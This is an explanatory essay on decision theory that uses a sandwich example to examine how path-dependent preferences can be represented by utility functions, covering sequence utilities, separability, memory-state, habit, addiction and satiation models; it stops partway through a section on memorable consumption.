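# Representing path-dependent preferences with a utility function: wanting a jam sandwich after a peanut butter one

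## The sandwich example and what a utility function is

A preference between present options is path-dependent if a different past would reverse it. For example, a woman who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich wants jam next, but if she had just eaten a jam sandwich, she would want peanut butter. *History-dependent Preferences* (Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer, 2026) builds a theory of choice on similar everyday facts, such as a child growing restless with a toy or a coffee drinker finding the next cup less appealing after many cups.

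Her preferences are a puzzle only in decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to. Decision theorists usually describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. No pair of numbers, one for peanut butter (P) and one for jam (J), works for this woman. The description has to change, and there is more than one way to change it.

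### Preferences, and the numbers that represent them

A preference relation is a set of comparisons that one person makes among the items on a fixed list. The notation x ≻ y means that she prefers x to y, x ~ y means that she is indifferent between them, and x ≽ y means that one or the other holds, so she considers x at least as good as y. The sandwich example depends on asymmetry, which means that if x ≻ y, then y ≻ x is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts this property as part of the meaning of preference.

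Economists usually add two more conditions. Completeness means that for any two items x and y on the list, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. A relation that lacks it leaves some pairs unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Someone who likes cherries better than blueberries, and blueberries better than strawberries, should like cherries better than strawberries.

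In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman uses a sheet of lined paper to explain how preferences can be represented by numbers. Jill writes down some foods, putting the ones she prefers in higher rows and the ones between which she is indifferent in the same row. Her preferences are complete, so every food has a row, and transitive, so no food needs more than one. Any numbering of the rows that gives higher rows higher numbers is a utility function for Jill. The foods on the sheet are its domain, the set of things to which the function assigns numbers.

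Only the order of the numbers matters here. They do not measure pleasure, and a person can prefer the sandwich they would enjoy less. Dolgopolov and colleagues cite surveys of experiments in which people sought variety even though they enjoyed the products they picked less. A utility function for those people still gives the higher number to what they prefer.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended utility functions to gambles. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* describes their result as an axiomatic derivation, which constructs the function from assumptions about a person's preferences over gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of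 choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living on it has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying home has utility 100 either way. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the person prefers the boat. If the 200 were 120, the three outcomes would keep their order, but the boat's expected utility would fall to 70 and the person would prefer to stay home. When chance is involved, the sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, but the sandwich example involves no chance and needs only the order.

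### The reversal test

That she wants jam after peanut butter proves nothing by itself. A person who prefers jam at every meal of her life also wants jam after peanut butter, and the numbers u(J) = 1 and u(P) = 0 represent her without any trouble. To find path dependence one has to know what she wants after the other history too, a history being the ordered list of what she has eaten so far. With one sandwich eaten there are two possible histories, and four patterns of strict preference:

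| Person | After eating P, prefers | After eating J, prefers | Utility function on {P, J} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants jam | J | J | any with u(J) > u(P) |
| Always wants peanut butter | P | P | any with u(P) > u(J) |
| Wants a change | J | P | none |
| Wants the same again | P | J | none |

The sandwich eater wants a change. The creature of habit in the bottom row also reverses her preference, and her preferences are no easier to represent with a utility function. They are also plausible. Psychologists have described a "mere exposure effect", which Dolgopolov and colleagues also mention, in which people like a thing more the more often they encounter it.

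The proof that no function on {P, J} represents the sandwich eater takes two lines. Suppose that some function u does.

- After P she prefers J, so u(J) > u(P).
- After J she prefers P, so u(P) > u(J), and no two numbers satisfy both conditions.

After either history, her preferences over the two sandwiches are complete and transitive, because she strictly ranks one above the other. Combining the two rankings without their histories gives both J ≻ P and P ≻ J. This violates asymmetry, so the combined relation is not a preference relation on {P, J}. Setting u(P) = u(J) would represent indifference, but she is not indifferent after either history. Expected utility has the same problem, because a sandwich she is sure to get is a gamble with probability 1. Representing both rankings would still require u(J) > u(P) and u(P) > u(J).

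This result applies only to the domain {P, J}, which on one respectable view was the wrong domain all along. Hausman, quoting the economist Kenneth Arrow, holds that the description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent". He has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" without further detail, but he has one at seven in the morning with cereal and another on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Thoma reports a more exact rule from the philosopher James Joyce, that a description is incomplete if the person would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome with it absent. The sandwich eater presumably likes jam after peanut butter better than jam after jam. If so, "a jam sandwich" is an incomplete description for her because it omits what she ate before.

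Schwarz notes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that economists often treat utility as a function of material goods, whereas he lets it reflect everything the person cares about. The sandwich eater has no utility function in the economists' sense. She may well have one in Schwarz's sense, but it will depend on more than sandwiches.

### Three things the example could mean

The phrase "she wants jam after peanut butter" is ambiguous, and a representation that suits one meaning can be wrong for another.

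On the simplest reading, the example describes a choice she makes now, given what she has already eaten. After finishing a peanut butter sandwich, she is offered one of each kind and takes the jam. The example supplies exactly two comparisons: she prefers jam after eating peanut butter, and peanut butter after eating jam. Dolgopolov and colleagues assume much more, namely a preference relation that ranks every pair of an option and a history against every other such pair. It must therefore also compare having jam after peanut butter with having peanut butter after jam. No one faces that choice at the table, because only one of the two histories is hers by the time she chooses. Perhaps she can make the comparison by reflecting on it, but her choices at the table don't settle it.

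The phrase could also describe a plan. Suppose that on Sunday she chooses her lunches for Monday and Tuesday. Her options are now the ordered pairs PP, PJ, JP and JJ, where PJ means peanut butter first and then jam. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) found that when people chose between explicitly laid-out sequences, the value of a sequence was not simply the sum of the values of its parts.

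The sandwich eater's choices at the table don't determine how she ranks the sequences beforehand, and her ranking doesn't determine her choices. If she plans in line with her later tastes, she ranks PJ above PP and JP above JJ. But six of the 24 ways to rank four sequences without ties meet both conditions, and some of these put PJ above JP while others put it below. She also doesn't have to plan in line with her later tastes. She may think on Sunday that peanut butter twice in a row would suit her, and find on Tuesday that she has had enough of it.

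She might instead be holding an uneaten peanut butter sandwich and want to swap it for jam, then want to swap back once she has the jam. That would be much odder, because she hasn't eaten anything and so can't be tired of the taste. She would keep exchanging the same two sandwiches for as long as someone was willing to trade with her.

Reluctance to swap what one already has is the more familiar pattern. In an example from Schwarz, Emily can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red more or less arbitrarily, and later turns down £1 to exchange it for the blue. Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?*, imagines an agent with the same attachment to whichever pizza topping it already has. Another of his examples is much closer to the sandwich case. A traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. His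 preference depends only on his route, not on what he already has.

### Patterns that look similar

A preference cycle is what people are most likely to mistake for path dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She has all three preferences at once, given the same past. The sandwich eater has only one preference for any given past, and a single preference can't form a cycle.

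*Consistencies as meta-preferences* uses three Californian cities to illustrate that travelling in circles doesn't by itself mean a person is confused. Someone who would always rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, in San Jose than Berkeley, and in San Francisco than San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis. But someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to make the same kind of round trips.

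Someone who doesn't care which sandwich she gets can also alternate, if she happens to switch each time. Offering a penny to take the same kind again distinguishes this indifference from a wish for a change. The indifferent person accepts the penny, while the sandwich eater in the example refuses it if the change is worth more than a penny to her.

Sometimes what a person wants depends on the date rather than on what she has already eaten. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* compares a person who likes apples during the week and oranges at weekends with one who wants oranges only if she has been eating apples all week. Both may eat the same fruit on the same days for months. Changing what they eat during the week would tell them apart. If both are given oranges from Monday to Friday, the first will still want an orange on Saturday, but the second will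 no longer have her reason for wanting one.

Preferences can also depend on the menu of available options. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) give the example of a salad that is less attractive within sight and smell of a grilling steak. In an exercise from Schwarz, Amartya takes the medium slice of cake when there are three sizes, but would take the small slice if there were only small and medium. The sandwich eater has the same menu both times, one P and one J, so the menu can't explain her reversal.

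Learning is harder to distinguish from path-dependent preference. Someone who has never tasted jam may try it, dislike it, and go back to peanut butter for good. Her preference technically meets the definition of path dependence, since it would have been different had she eaten something else. But the jam sandwich changed her preference by giving her information about jam, and such changes stop once she has nothing left to learn. The sandwich eater has had hundreds of each, knows exactly what both taste like, and still wants to switch after eating either one. Real people who seek variety seem to be at least partly like the sandwich eater. Dolgopolov and colleagues, relying on 1995 work by Read and Loewenstein, say that uncertainty and the search for information cannot fully explain variety-seeking.

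### Four answers and three disputes

There are four main proposals for representing the sandwich eater. The first assigns utilities to whole sequences of meals, such as PJ and PP, rather than to single sandwiches. The second adds a memory of past meals, such as "the last sandwich was P", to the state. The state is the description of the present situation on which choice and utility may depend. The third gives her a different utility function after each history, and each function ranks only what comes next. The fourth, which follows Wentworth, replaces the single function with a committee whose members must all agree to any change, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

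The proposals differ on three questions. It is unclear how much of the past a representation has to keep. Remembering her last sandwich may be enough in this case, but Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, points out that for some preferences the relevant state may be the entire history. People also disagree about whether a trader could offer her a series of trades, each of which she would willingly accept, that would leave her with the sandwich she started with and less money. Finally, a utility function defined over complete histories can fit so many patterns of behaviour that it is reasonable to doubt whether it rules any out.

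## First answer: give utilities to whole sequences of meals

A utility function on whole sequences of meals is a sequence utility, and the sandwich eater can have one even though she has none on {P, J}. For two meals it needs four numbers:

| Sequence | PJ | JP | PP | JJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose she still ranks the sequences this way when she is at the table. Once she has eaten peanut butter, she can only complete PJ (utility 5) or PP (utility 4), so she takes jam. Once she has eaten jam, she can only complete JP (5) or JJ (2), so she takes peanut butter. Both halves of the reversal come from the same utility function, with her earlier meal changing only which sequences are still open to her.

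The example requires only that U(PJ) > U(PP) and U(JP) > U(JJ), and the rest of the table is arbitrary. We can get these numbers by scoring 2 for each peanut butter sandwich, 1 for each jam sandwich and 2 for a change. PP then scores 4, JJ scores 2, and either mixed sequence scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. On this scoring she prefers peanut butter to jam, but a change adds more utility than replacing a jam sandwich with a peanut butter one.

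### Whether changing the domain is cheating

The utility of an imagined future can depend on any property of that future, including the order in which someone eats two sandwiches. This may look like a trick to rescue utility functions by changing what they are about, but de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, defends this kind of freedom against people who think that utility can depend only on one's own future experiences. De Blanc points out that a person's utility can depend on how many people in the future have ice cream cones, for example, and the person's preferences over gambles will still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

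In the comments under that essay, readers argued about a traveller who prefers Alaska when in Boston, Boston when in California, and California when in Alaska. One reader claimed that a utility function could express this. Another agreed, but only because the new description had removed the intransitivity. Describing the sandwiches as sequences likewise removes a contradiction. "Jam over peanut butter" contradicts "peanut butter over jam", but "PJ over PP" and "JP over JJ" are compatible because they compare four different sequences. The new description is legitimate because the example assumes that she cares about the differences between those sequences.

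People who evaluate plans have to value whole sequences anyway. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock imagines someone who wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, which a friend will provide if she eats a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would get her the ice cream, but it's a poor plan because ice cream is worth much less to her straight after a pickle. Adding the usual value of ice cream to the value of a pickle would therefore overstate the plan's value. The pickle case is milder than the sandwich case, since she may still prefer ice cream to no ice cream after the pickle, only less strongly.

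### When a sequence utility exists

If her ranking of a finite list of sequences is complete and transitive, a utility function can assign each sequence the number of sequences she ranks below it. In the two-meal case, JJ gets 0, PP gets 1, and PJ and JP get 2 each.

An endless list needs an adjustment, because a sequence may have infinitely many others below it. We can number the sequences 1, 2, 3 and so on in any order, and give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The utility of a sequence is the total weight of everything she ranks below it, which cannot exceed 1. If she prefers x to y, then x has the larger total, because y is below x and, by transitivity, so is everything below y. If she is indifferent between them, the same sequences lie below both, so the totals are equal.

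A set is countable if you can number its members in this way. The finite sequences of sandwiches are countable because you can list the two of length one, then the four of length two, and so on. Dolgopolov and colleagues also use countability for their pairs of an option and a history, where a utility function exists if and only if preferences are complete and transitive.

The guarantee doesn't extend to uncountable sets. The standard counterexample, which also comes up in the comments on de Blanc's essay, is lexicographic preference. Suppose someone cares first about the amount of peanut butter and considers the amount of jam only to break ties, and both amounts can vary continuously. Each amount of peanut butter then needs its own interval of utilities, with more jam ranked higher within it, but the number line can't contain uncountably many separate intervals. Infinite sequences of meals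 also form an uncountable set, so a theory about them needs a further assumption, usually continuity.

### Why a sum over meals fails

Economists seldom use a sequence utility as free as the one in the table. They usually assume that it is separable, meaning that it is a sum of one term per meal, with each term depending on that meal alone. For a first meal x and a second meal y, this means U(xy) = u1(x) + u2(y). No function of this form represents the sandwich eater:

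- U(PJ) > U(PP) means u1(P) + u2(J) > u1(P) + u2(P), so u2(J) > u2(P).
- U(JP) > U(JJ) means u1(J) + u2(P) > u1(J) + u2(J), so u2(P) > u2(J).

This is the same contradiction that arose with the domain {P, J}, now at the second meal. A separable function gives jam at the second meal a fixed value, but how much she values it depends on what she ate first.

A single quantity tests any given two-meal function for separability:

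U(PJ) + U(JP) − U(PP) − U(JJ)

For the numbers in the table, this quantity is 5 + 5 − 4 − 2 = 4. If U is separable, the quantity is zero, because each of the terms u1(P), u1(J), u2(P) and u2(J) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Conversely, if the quantity is zero, U is separable, because we can set u1(x) = U(xP) and u2(y) = U(Py) − U(PP), and then u1(x) + u2(y) = U(xy) for all four sequences.

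When only the order of the numbers matters, the test quantity [U(PJ) − U(PP)] + [U(JP) − U(JJ)] can be nonzero just because of which numbers we chose. For example, if someone always prefers jam and has PP = 1, PJ = 2, JP = 3 and JJ = 5, the result is −1, but lowering JJ to 4 makes it zero without changing the order. No renumbering that keeps the order can make it zero for the sandwich eater, because both brackets are positive under any numbers that represent her preferences. For someone who wants the same sandwich again, both are negative.

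*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes weak from strong separability. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two lists that differ in one position never depends on what is in the other positions. They are strongly separable if this also holds for lists that differ in several positions at once. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that complete and transitive preferences have an additive representation exactly when they are strongly separable, provided that at least three positions matter and some technical conditions hold. The sandwich eater's preferences aren't weakly separable, so they have no additive representation.

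Schwarz also offers a way to keep treating utility as a sum. He suggests that when preferences over some list are not separable, the list may have left out something the person wants for its own sake. For example, someone who likes wine occasionally but not every day cares about more than whether each day has wine in it. On the scoring above, the sandwich eater's utility is a sum over three desires: for peanut butter, for jam and for a change. It still isn't a sum over individual meals, because whether she gets a change depends on two meals together.

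### How economists came to assume separability

The assumption entered economics largely through a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, present it, his discounted-utility model values a sequence of consumption c0, c1, c2 and so on as

U = u(c0) + u(c1)/(1 + ρ) + u(c2)/(1 + ρ)² + …

where ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. This is stricter than separability, because the same function u applies in every period and only the discount changes. A sandwich eater who fitted the model would need u(J) > u(P) for one half of her reversal and u(P) > u(J) for the other, whatever her discount rate.

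Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this form. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's article was mainly about how to measure utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. In 1952 Samuelson noted that the wine he drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow can be expected to affect how he trades off wine against milk today.

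Tjalling Koopmans later gave the model a set of axioms. The postulates in Koopmans (1960), *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, include "the absence of intertemporal complementarity". According to *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, this means that if a person ranks one first-period option at least as high as another given some future, she does so given every other future too. The four numbers violate this rule. With jam to follow, she would rather start with peanut butter (PJ = 5, JJ = 2), but with peanut butter to follow, she would rather start with jam (JP = 5, PP = 4). Koopmans himself had doubts about the rule because he saw no clear reason why goods should complement each other only within a single period.

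Frederick and colleagues give an example close to the sandwich case. Under the model, a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight must not depend on whether she had Italian last night. They see no compelling reason for this requirement, and they attribute the model's success to its simplicity and elegance. They also observe that people who depart from the model don't generally think they made a mistake. So the sandwich eater's preferences don't fit a convenient formula, but that is no reason to call them irrational.

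Experiments have also found departures from separability. Ghazaryan (2018), in *History-Based Choice between Consumption Streams*, recounts one in which George Loewenstein asked 37 undergraduates to plan three weekends of dinners. When the third dinner was at home, 84% preferred a fancy French dinner on the second weekend to one on the first. When the third was a fancy lobster dinner, only 46% did. Within each question, the third dinner was the same for both options, so it couldn't affect the choice under a separable function. Yet the percentages imply that at least 14 of the 37 students switched the French dinner to the first weekend when the third dinner was lobster. This violates strong separability but not weak separability, because the two plans differ on two weekends. The students' choice also depended on a later meal, whereas the sandwich eater's choice at the table depends on an earlier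 one.

### The coin-flip test

Gambles also show what separability leaves out. Suppose that on Sunday she can choose between two coin flips. One gives her PJ on heads and JP on tails, while the other gives her PP on heads and JJ on tails. Both flips give her a 50% chance of peanut butter at each meal.

A person with a separable function must be indifferent between the flips. Both have the expected utility ½[u1(P) + u1(J)] + ½[u2(P) + u2(J)], because only the chances of each sandwich at each meal enter the sum. The sandwich eater prefers the flip between PJ and JP, which is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5 to her, to the flip between PP and JJ, which is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3. The gap of 2 is half the test quantity. It also equals the bonus for a change in the scoring above, because the first flip guarantees a change and the second rules one out.

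People in the laboratory are not indifferent either. In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) found that their subjects were, on average, averse to correlation between outcomes at different times. The two sandwiches in the flip between PP and JJ are correlated, since the first reveals that the second will be the same.

Such a result is evidence against separable functions, but not evidence that people reverse their preferences. Someone with PP = 0, PJ = JP = 3 and JJ = 4 wants jam at every meal, whatever she has eaten. She still values the flip between PJ and JP at 3 and the flip between PP and JJ at 2, because the first guarantees her one jam sandwich. Only the reversal test would distinguish her from the sandwich eater.

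### What the expected-utility axioms require

These preferences are consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as long as the outcomes of the gambles are whole sequences. Completeness and transitivity then apply to gambles over PJ, JP, PP and JJ. Since she prefers PJ to PP and PP to JJ, continuity requires that some gamble between PJ and JJ is as good to her as PP. With the numbers in the table, that gamble has a 2/3 chance of PJ and a 1/3 chance of JJ, because 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4. The 4 therefore represents both PP's place in the order and which gamble between PJ and JJ she finds equally good.

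The remaining axiom is independence, which Fishburn and Wakker describe as the most central idea in risk theory since the mid-twentieth century. It requires that if she prefers PJ to PP, she also prefers a coin flip between PJ and JJ to a coin flip between PP and JJ. She does, since the first coin flip has an expected utility of 3.5 and the second has an expected utility of 3.

Frederick and colleagues explain why this axiom is fundamentally different from separability. The two are easy to confuse because both require her to ignore something that two options have in common. In the coin flips, the common element is JJ, which she gets only if the coin lands the other way. If she eats PJ, she never eats JJ, so it is plausible that JJ shouldn't affect how good PJ is. When she compares PJ with PP, the common element is a peanut butter sandwich that she does eat, and she can still taste it when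 she picks the next one. A person can therefore accept the independence axiom without exception and still want a different sandwich the second time.

### Splitting the total between the meals

A sequence utility can still have one term per meal if the second term can depend on the first meal. We can then write U(xy) = u1(x) + u2(y | x), where u2(y | x) is the contribution of y when it comes after x. This is always possible, because for any function u1 we can define u2(y | x) as U(xy) − u1(x).

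Because u1 can be anything, the split is far from unique. Ghazaryan's method gives the first meal the lowest total that could still follow it, and leaves the remainder to the second meal. Applied to the four numbers, it gives a different split from the scoring of sandwiches and changes:

| Term | Scoring sandwiches and changes | Ghazaryan's method |
|---|---|---|
| First meal P | 2 | 4 |
| First meal J | 1 | 2 |
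| P after P | 2 | 0 |
| J after P | 3 | 1 |
| P after J | 4 | 3 |
| J after J | 1 | 0 |

Both columns add up to the same four totals. In both, J is worth 1 more than P after peanut butter and 3 less than P after jam. The 4 in the right-hand column is only the share of the total that the method assigns to a first peanut butter sandwich, not a measure of the pleasure of eating it.

Ghazaryan proves that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over sequences of a fixed length always have a representation of this kind. He adds two axioms to make the representation unique, up to the choice of unit and zero. Diagonal Independence applies the usual independence axiom only to constant sequences, which offer the same thing at every meal. Constant Equivalence requires every sequence to have a constant sequence that the person finds equally good.

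The sandwich eater can't satisfy both axioms if peanut butter and jam are the only foods. A constant sequence can offer the same gamble between P and J at each meal, but Diagonal Independence implies that no such sequence is better than PP. She prefers PJ to PP, so no constant sequence is as good as PJ. A third food she would love to eat twice in a row could solve the problem, but it seems odd for the uniqueness of her sandwich utilities to depend on such a food.

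Ghazaryan's framework also can't express the coin-flip test, because it mixes sequences meal by meal. An even mixture of PJ and JP is "an even chance of each sandwich at both meals", and so is an even mixture of PP and JJ. The two flips are therefore the same object in the framework, so it can't represent a preference for one over the other.

### What it costs

Every extra meal doubles the number of sequences, since each sequence can continue with either sandwich. Five lunches allow 32 sequences, ten allow 1,024, and thirty allow more than a billion. A separable function would need only two numbers per meal, or 60 for the thirty lunches, but a general sequence utility may need a separate number for every sequence. The existence proof also assumes a complete ranking, and it is hard to believe anyone has ranked a billion possible months of lunches.

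Pollock makes a similar calculation about minds in general. Three hundred two-way distinctions give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, while he puts the number of elementary particles in the universe at 10⁷⁸. He concludes that people can't store a full preference ranking. He proposes instead storing values for simple things, assuming by default that they add up, and recording the exceptions, such as ice cream after a pickle. In his example, this reduces 2³⁰⁰ entries to around 300.

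The saving depends on exceptions being rare, but for the sandwich eater every meal interacts with the one before it. Her case may still be manageable. If only neighbouring meals interact, she needs four numbers for each of the 299 neighbouring pairs in 300 lunches, or 1,196 in total. If the scoring of 2 for peanut butter, 1 for jam and 2 for a change holds throughout, she needs only three numbers, and at each lunch she has to remember only her last sandwich. But a sequence utility could instead make her three-hundredth lunch depend on her first, and that freedom is also why critics suspect that such a function can fit any behaviour.

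## Second answer: add a memory of past meals to the state

The second answer adds the sandwich eater's last sandwich to the state, as a memory variable that summarizes the history. If she cares only about what she eats and whether it differs from the sandwich before, she can choose her next lunch knowing just what is on offer and what she ate last. She doesn't have to rank whole sequences.

### Remembering the last sandwich

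Suppose that a peanut butter sandwich is worth 3 to her and a jam sandwich is worth 2, but repeating the last sandwich costs her 2. The utility of her next sandwich then depends on both the sandwich and the memory:

| Last sandwich | P next | J next | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | P |
| P | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | J |
| J | 3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | P |

A single function, u(next, last), can now represent wanting jam after peanut butter and peanut butter after jam. It has to satisfy u(J, P) > u(P, P) and u(P, J) > u(J, J), which can both hold, unlike the conditions on {P, J}.

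Adding the utilities of two meals gives PJ = 3 + 2 = 5, JP = 2 + 3 = 5, PP = 3 + 1 = 4 and JJ = 2 + 0 = 2. The sequence utility gave the same totals, but by adding a bonus for a change instead of subtracting a penalty for a repeat. Over more meals, the two totals differ by an amount that depends only on the number of meals, so both methods rank sequences of the same length the same way.

The penalty for repeating a sandwich has to be more than 1, because she prefers peanut butter to jam by 1 in the first place. If she is only a little tired of peanut butter, with a penalty of 0.5, a second peanut butter sandwich is worth 2.5 to her, which is still more than jam. The creature of habit, who wants the same sandwich again, needs a bonus for repeating, which must also be more than 1. With a bonus of 2, a second jam sandwich is worth 4 to her and a change to peanut butter is worth only 3.

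### Planning ahead

A planner has to consider that the sandwich she eats now will be her memory at the next meal. Suppose that the second of two meals counts double, perhaps because she will have more time to enjoy it. Backward induction finds the best plan by starting with the last meal:

1. If she has eaten P, her best second meal is J, which is worth 2, or 4 after doubling.
2. If she has eaten J, her best second meal is P, which is worth 3, or 6 after doubling.
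3. Starting with P therefore gives 3 + 4 = 7, and starting with J gives 2 + 6 = 8.

The planner eats the jam first, although she likes it less, so that she can enjoy peanut butter fully at the second meal, which has more weight. Someone who looks only at the next meal starts with peanut butter, because 3 is more than 2, and gets a total of 7. If the second meal has weight w, PJ is worth 3 + 2w and JP is worth 2 + 3w, so starting with jam is better whenever w is greater than 1. A planner who discounts later meals, as in Samuelson's model, starts with peanut butter.

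This method also takes far less work than comparing all of the more than one billion sequences of thirty lunches. At every lunch after the first, a planner who works backwards evaluates two sandwiches for each of two possible memories, which makes four options. The first lunch has only two options, so she evaluates 118 in total.

However, planning makes it harder to infer someone's tastes from her choices. Suppose that all meals count equally and repeating a sandwich lowers its utility by only 0.8. If she has just eaten peanut butter and has one meal left, she takes peanut butter again, because it is worth 2.2 and jam is worth 2. But if she has three meals to plan, her best sequence is PJP, which is worth 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, while PPP is worth 3 + 2.2 + 2.2 = 7.4. She takes jam at the second meal, even though she would enjoy peanut butter more then, so that peanut butter won't be a repeat at the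 third.

A seller can use prices to make up for a customer's lack of foresight. Puig (2022), in *Taste for Variety*, shows that a monopolist whose customers tire of products can steer them along any path of consumption, however shortsighted they are. In the example where the second meal counts double, suppose a pound is worth one unit of utility. Discounting jam by slightly more than £1 at the first meal would persuade the shortsighted eater to start with jam, raising the value of her two meals from 7 to 8. In Puig's model, the seller sets prices to keep the whole gain.

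### Habits and addictions

Economists usually use a quantity as the memory variable, such as how much wine someone has been drinking. In a common model of habit, utility depends on how far consumption exceeds a habitual level. Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970) makes part of that level depend on what the person consumed in the previous period. The more wine someone drank last week, the more they need this week to be equally satisfied.

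Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, use a stock that accumulates over a longer past. At each moment, a person's utility is

u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

where c is consumption of the habit-forming good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is the stock of past consumption. Leaving out what people spend to change the stock directly, it changes at the rate

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t)

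where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. The person chooses a plan that maximises total discounted utility over her life. As Becker and Murphy point out, this total is separable only if the stock counts as part of each moment's description, because past consumption affects how much a little more is worth now. The sandwich totals work in the same way, with the last sandwich in place of the stock.

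Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. A harmful addiction involves both tolerance, where the same amount gives less satisfaction than it used to, and reinforcement, where past consumption makes the person consume more. Both can occur together because choice depends on the difference between having the good and going without. Suppose that a day with a cigarette is worth 4 to a non-smoker and a day without one is worth 5, while for a habitual smoker the figures are 2 and 0. A day with a cigarette is worth less to the smoker than to the non-smoker, but only the smoker chooses to smoke, because a cigarette raises the value of the smoker's day by 2 and lowers the value of the non-smoker's by 1.

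The word "rational" in the title means that the person takes these effects into account. For example, if the creature of habit gets a bonus of 2 for repeating and has just eaten jam, another jam sandwich is worth 4 to her, while switching to peanut butter gives her 3 now and 5 at each later meal. With one meal left, she stays with jam. With two left, she is indifferent, since 4 + 4 = 3 + 5. With three left, she switches to peanut butter, because 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 is more than 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

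The same trade-off determines who becomes addicted. In Becker and Murphy's main worked case, where utility is quadratic, a person is potentially addicted if

(σ + 2δ) × αcS > −αSS

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, and αcS measures how much a larger stock raises the value of consuming a little more. The right-hand side measures how quickly additions to the stock become less beneficial, or more harmful, as the stock grows. The condition is easier to meet if she discounts the future heavily, which fits the common view that people who live for the present are more prone to harmful addictions.

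If the addictive effect is strong enough, there is a level of consumption above which a person consumes more and more, and below which they drift towards giving up. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why many people smoke heavily or not at all, with relatively few in between.

Even after people have settled into their habits, an ordinary utility function without the memory variable cannot always describe their long-run behaviour. In *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, Pollak gives a counterexample to a conjecture by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker about the existence of such a function. The creature of habit shows one way such a function can fail to exist. If she looks only at the next meal, she settles on whichever sandwich she ate first, so no ranking of P and J describes where she ends up.

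### Satiation

In satiation models, past consumption makes repetition less attractive. These models can resemble habit models because, in both, someone who has consumed a lot may get less utility from the same amount. They differ in how much she values consuming a little more.

Suppose x units of food are worth √x to someone with no habit or satiation. A habit of h units changes this to √(x − h), because only consumption above the habit counts. Satiation of s units changes it to √(s + x) − √s, as if she had already eaten s units and were continuing the same meal.

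| Memory | 9 units are worth | A tenth unit adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.16 |
| Habit of 5 units | 2 | 0.24 |
| Satiation of 16 units | 1 | 0.10 |

Habit and satiation both reduce the value of the nine units, but habit strengthens her desire for a tenth unit, while satiation weakens it.

The habit model subtracts a weighted sum of past consumption from present consumption. Puig describes most earlier models of variety-seeking, including those of Baucells and Sarin, as variants of this model with the effect reversed. Kareen Rozen derived the habit model from axioms about preferences in 2010, and He, Dyer and Butler did similar work on satiation in 2013.

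Puig has two objections to these satiation models. First, the models deal with how much of a good people consume, whereas someone choosing a restaurant or a sandwich picks one option from a list. Second, the models tie how quickly people tire of a good to how quickly they recover from it. Puig sees no reason for this, since someone might tire of oysters quickly and recover slowly, while the opposite might be true of chocolate.

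Puig's history-discounted utility model has separate parameters for the speeds of satiation and recovery. Each option has an intrinsic utility, which applies when the person isn't satiated at all. Every time she consumes the option, its utility is multiplied by a satiation parameter λ between 0 and 1. When she consumes something else, the option's utility recovers towards its intrinsic level at a rate that depends on a parameter β. If λ is ½, a first peanut butter sandwich is worth 3, a second in a row 1.5 and a third 0.75. She switches to jam after the first, because jam is worth 2 and a second peanut butter sandwich only 1.5. She would do the same for any λ below 2/3.

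People in the model also care about money, which they don't tire of, so Puig can measure satiation by how much someone would have to receive to give up an option after a particular history. With λ at ½ and a pound worth one unit of utility, the sandwich eater would give up her first peanut butter sandwich for £3 and her second for £1.50.

### Enjoying the memory itself

So far the memory has changed what the next sandwich is worth. Minardi and Savochkin (2019), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, consider people who get utility from remembering, as they might years after an exotic holiday. Each period contributes

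u(today's consumption) + M(past consumption)

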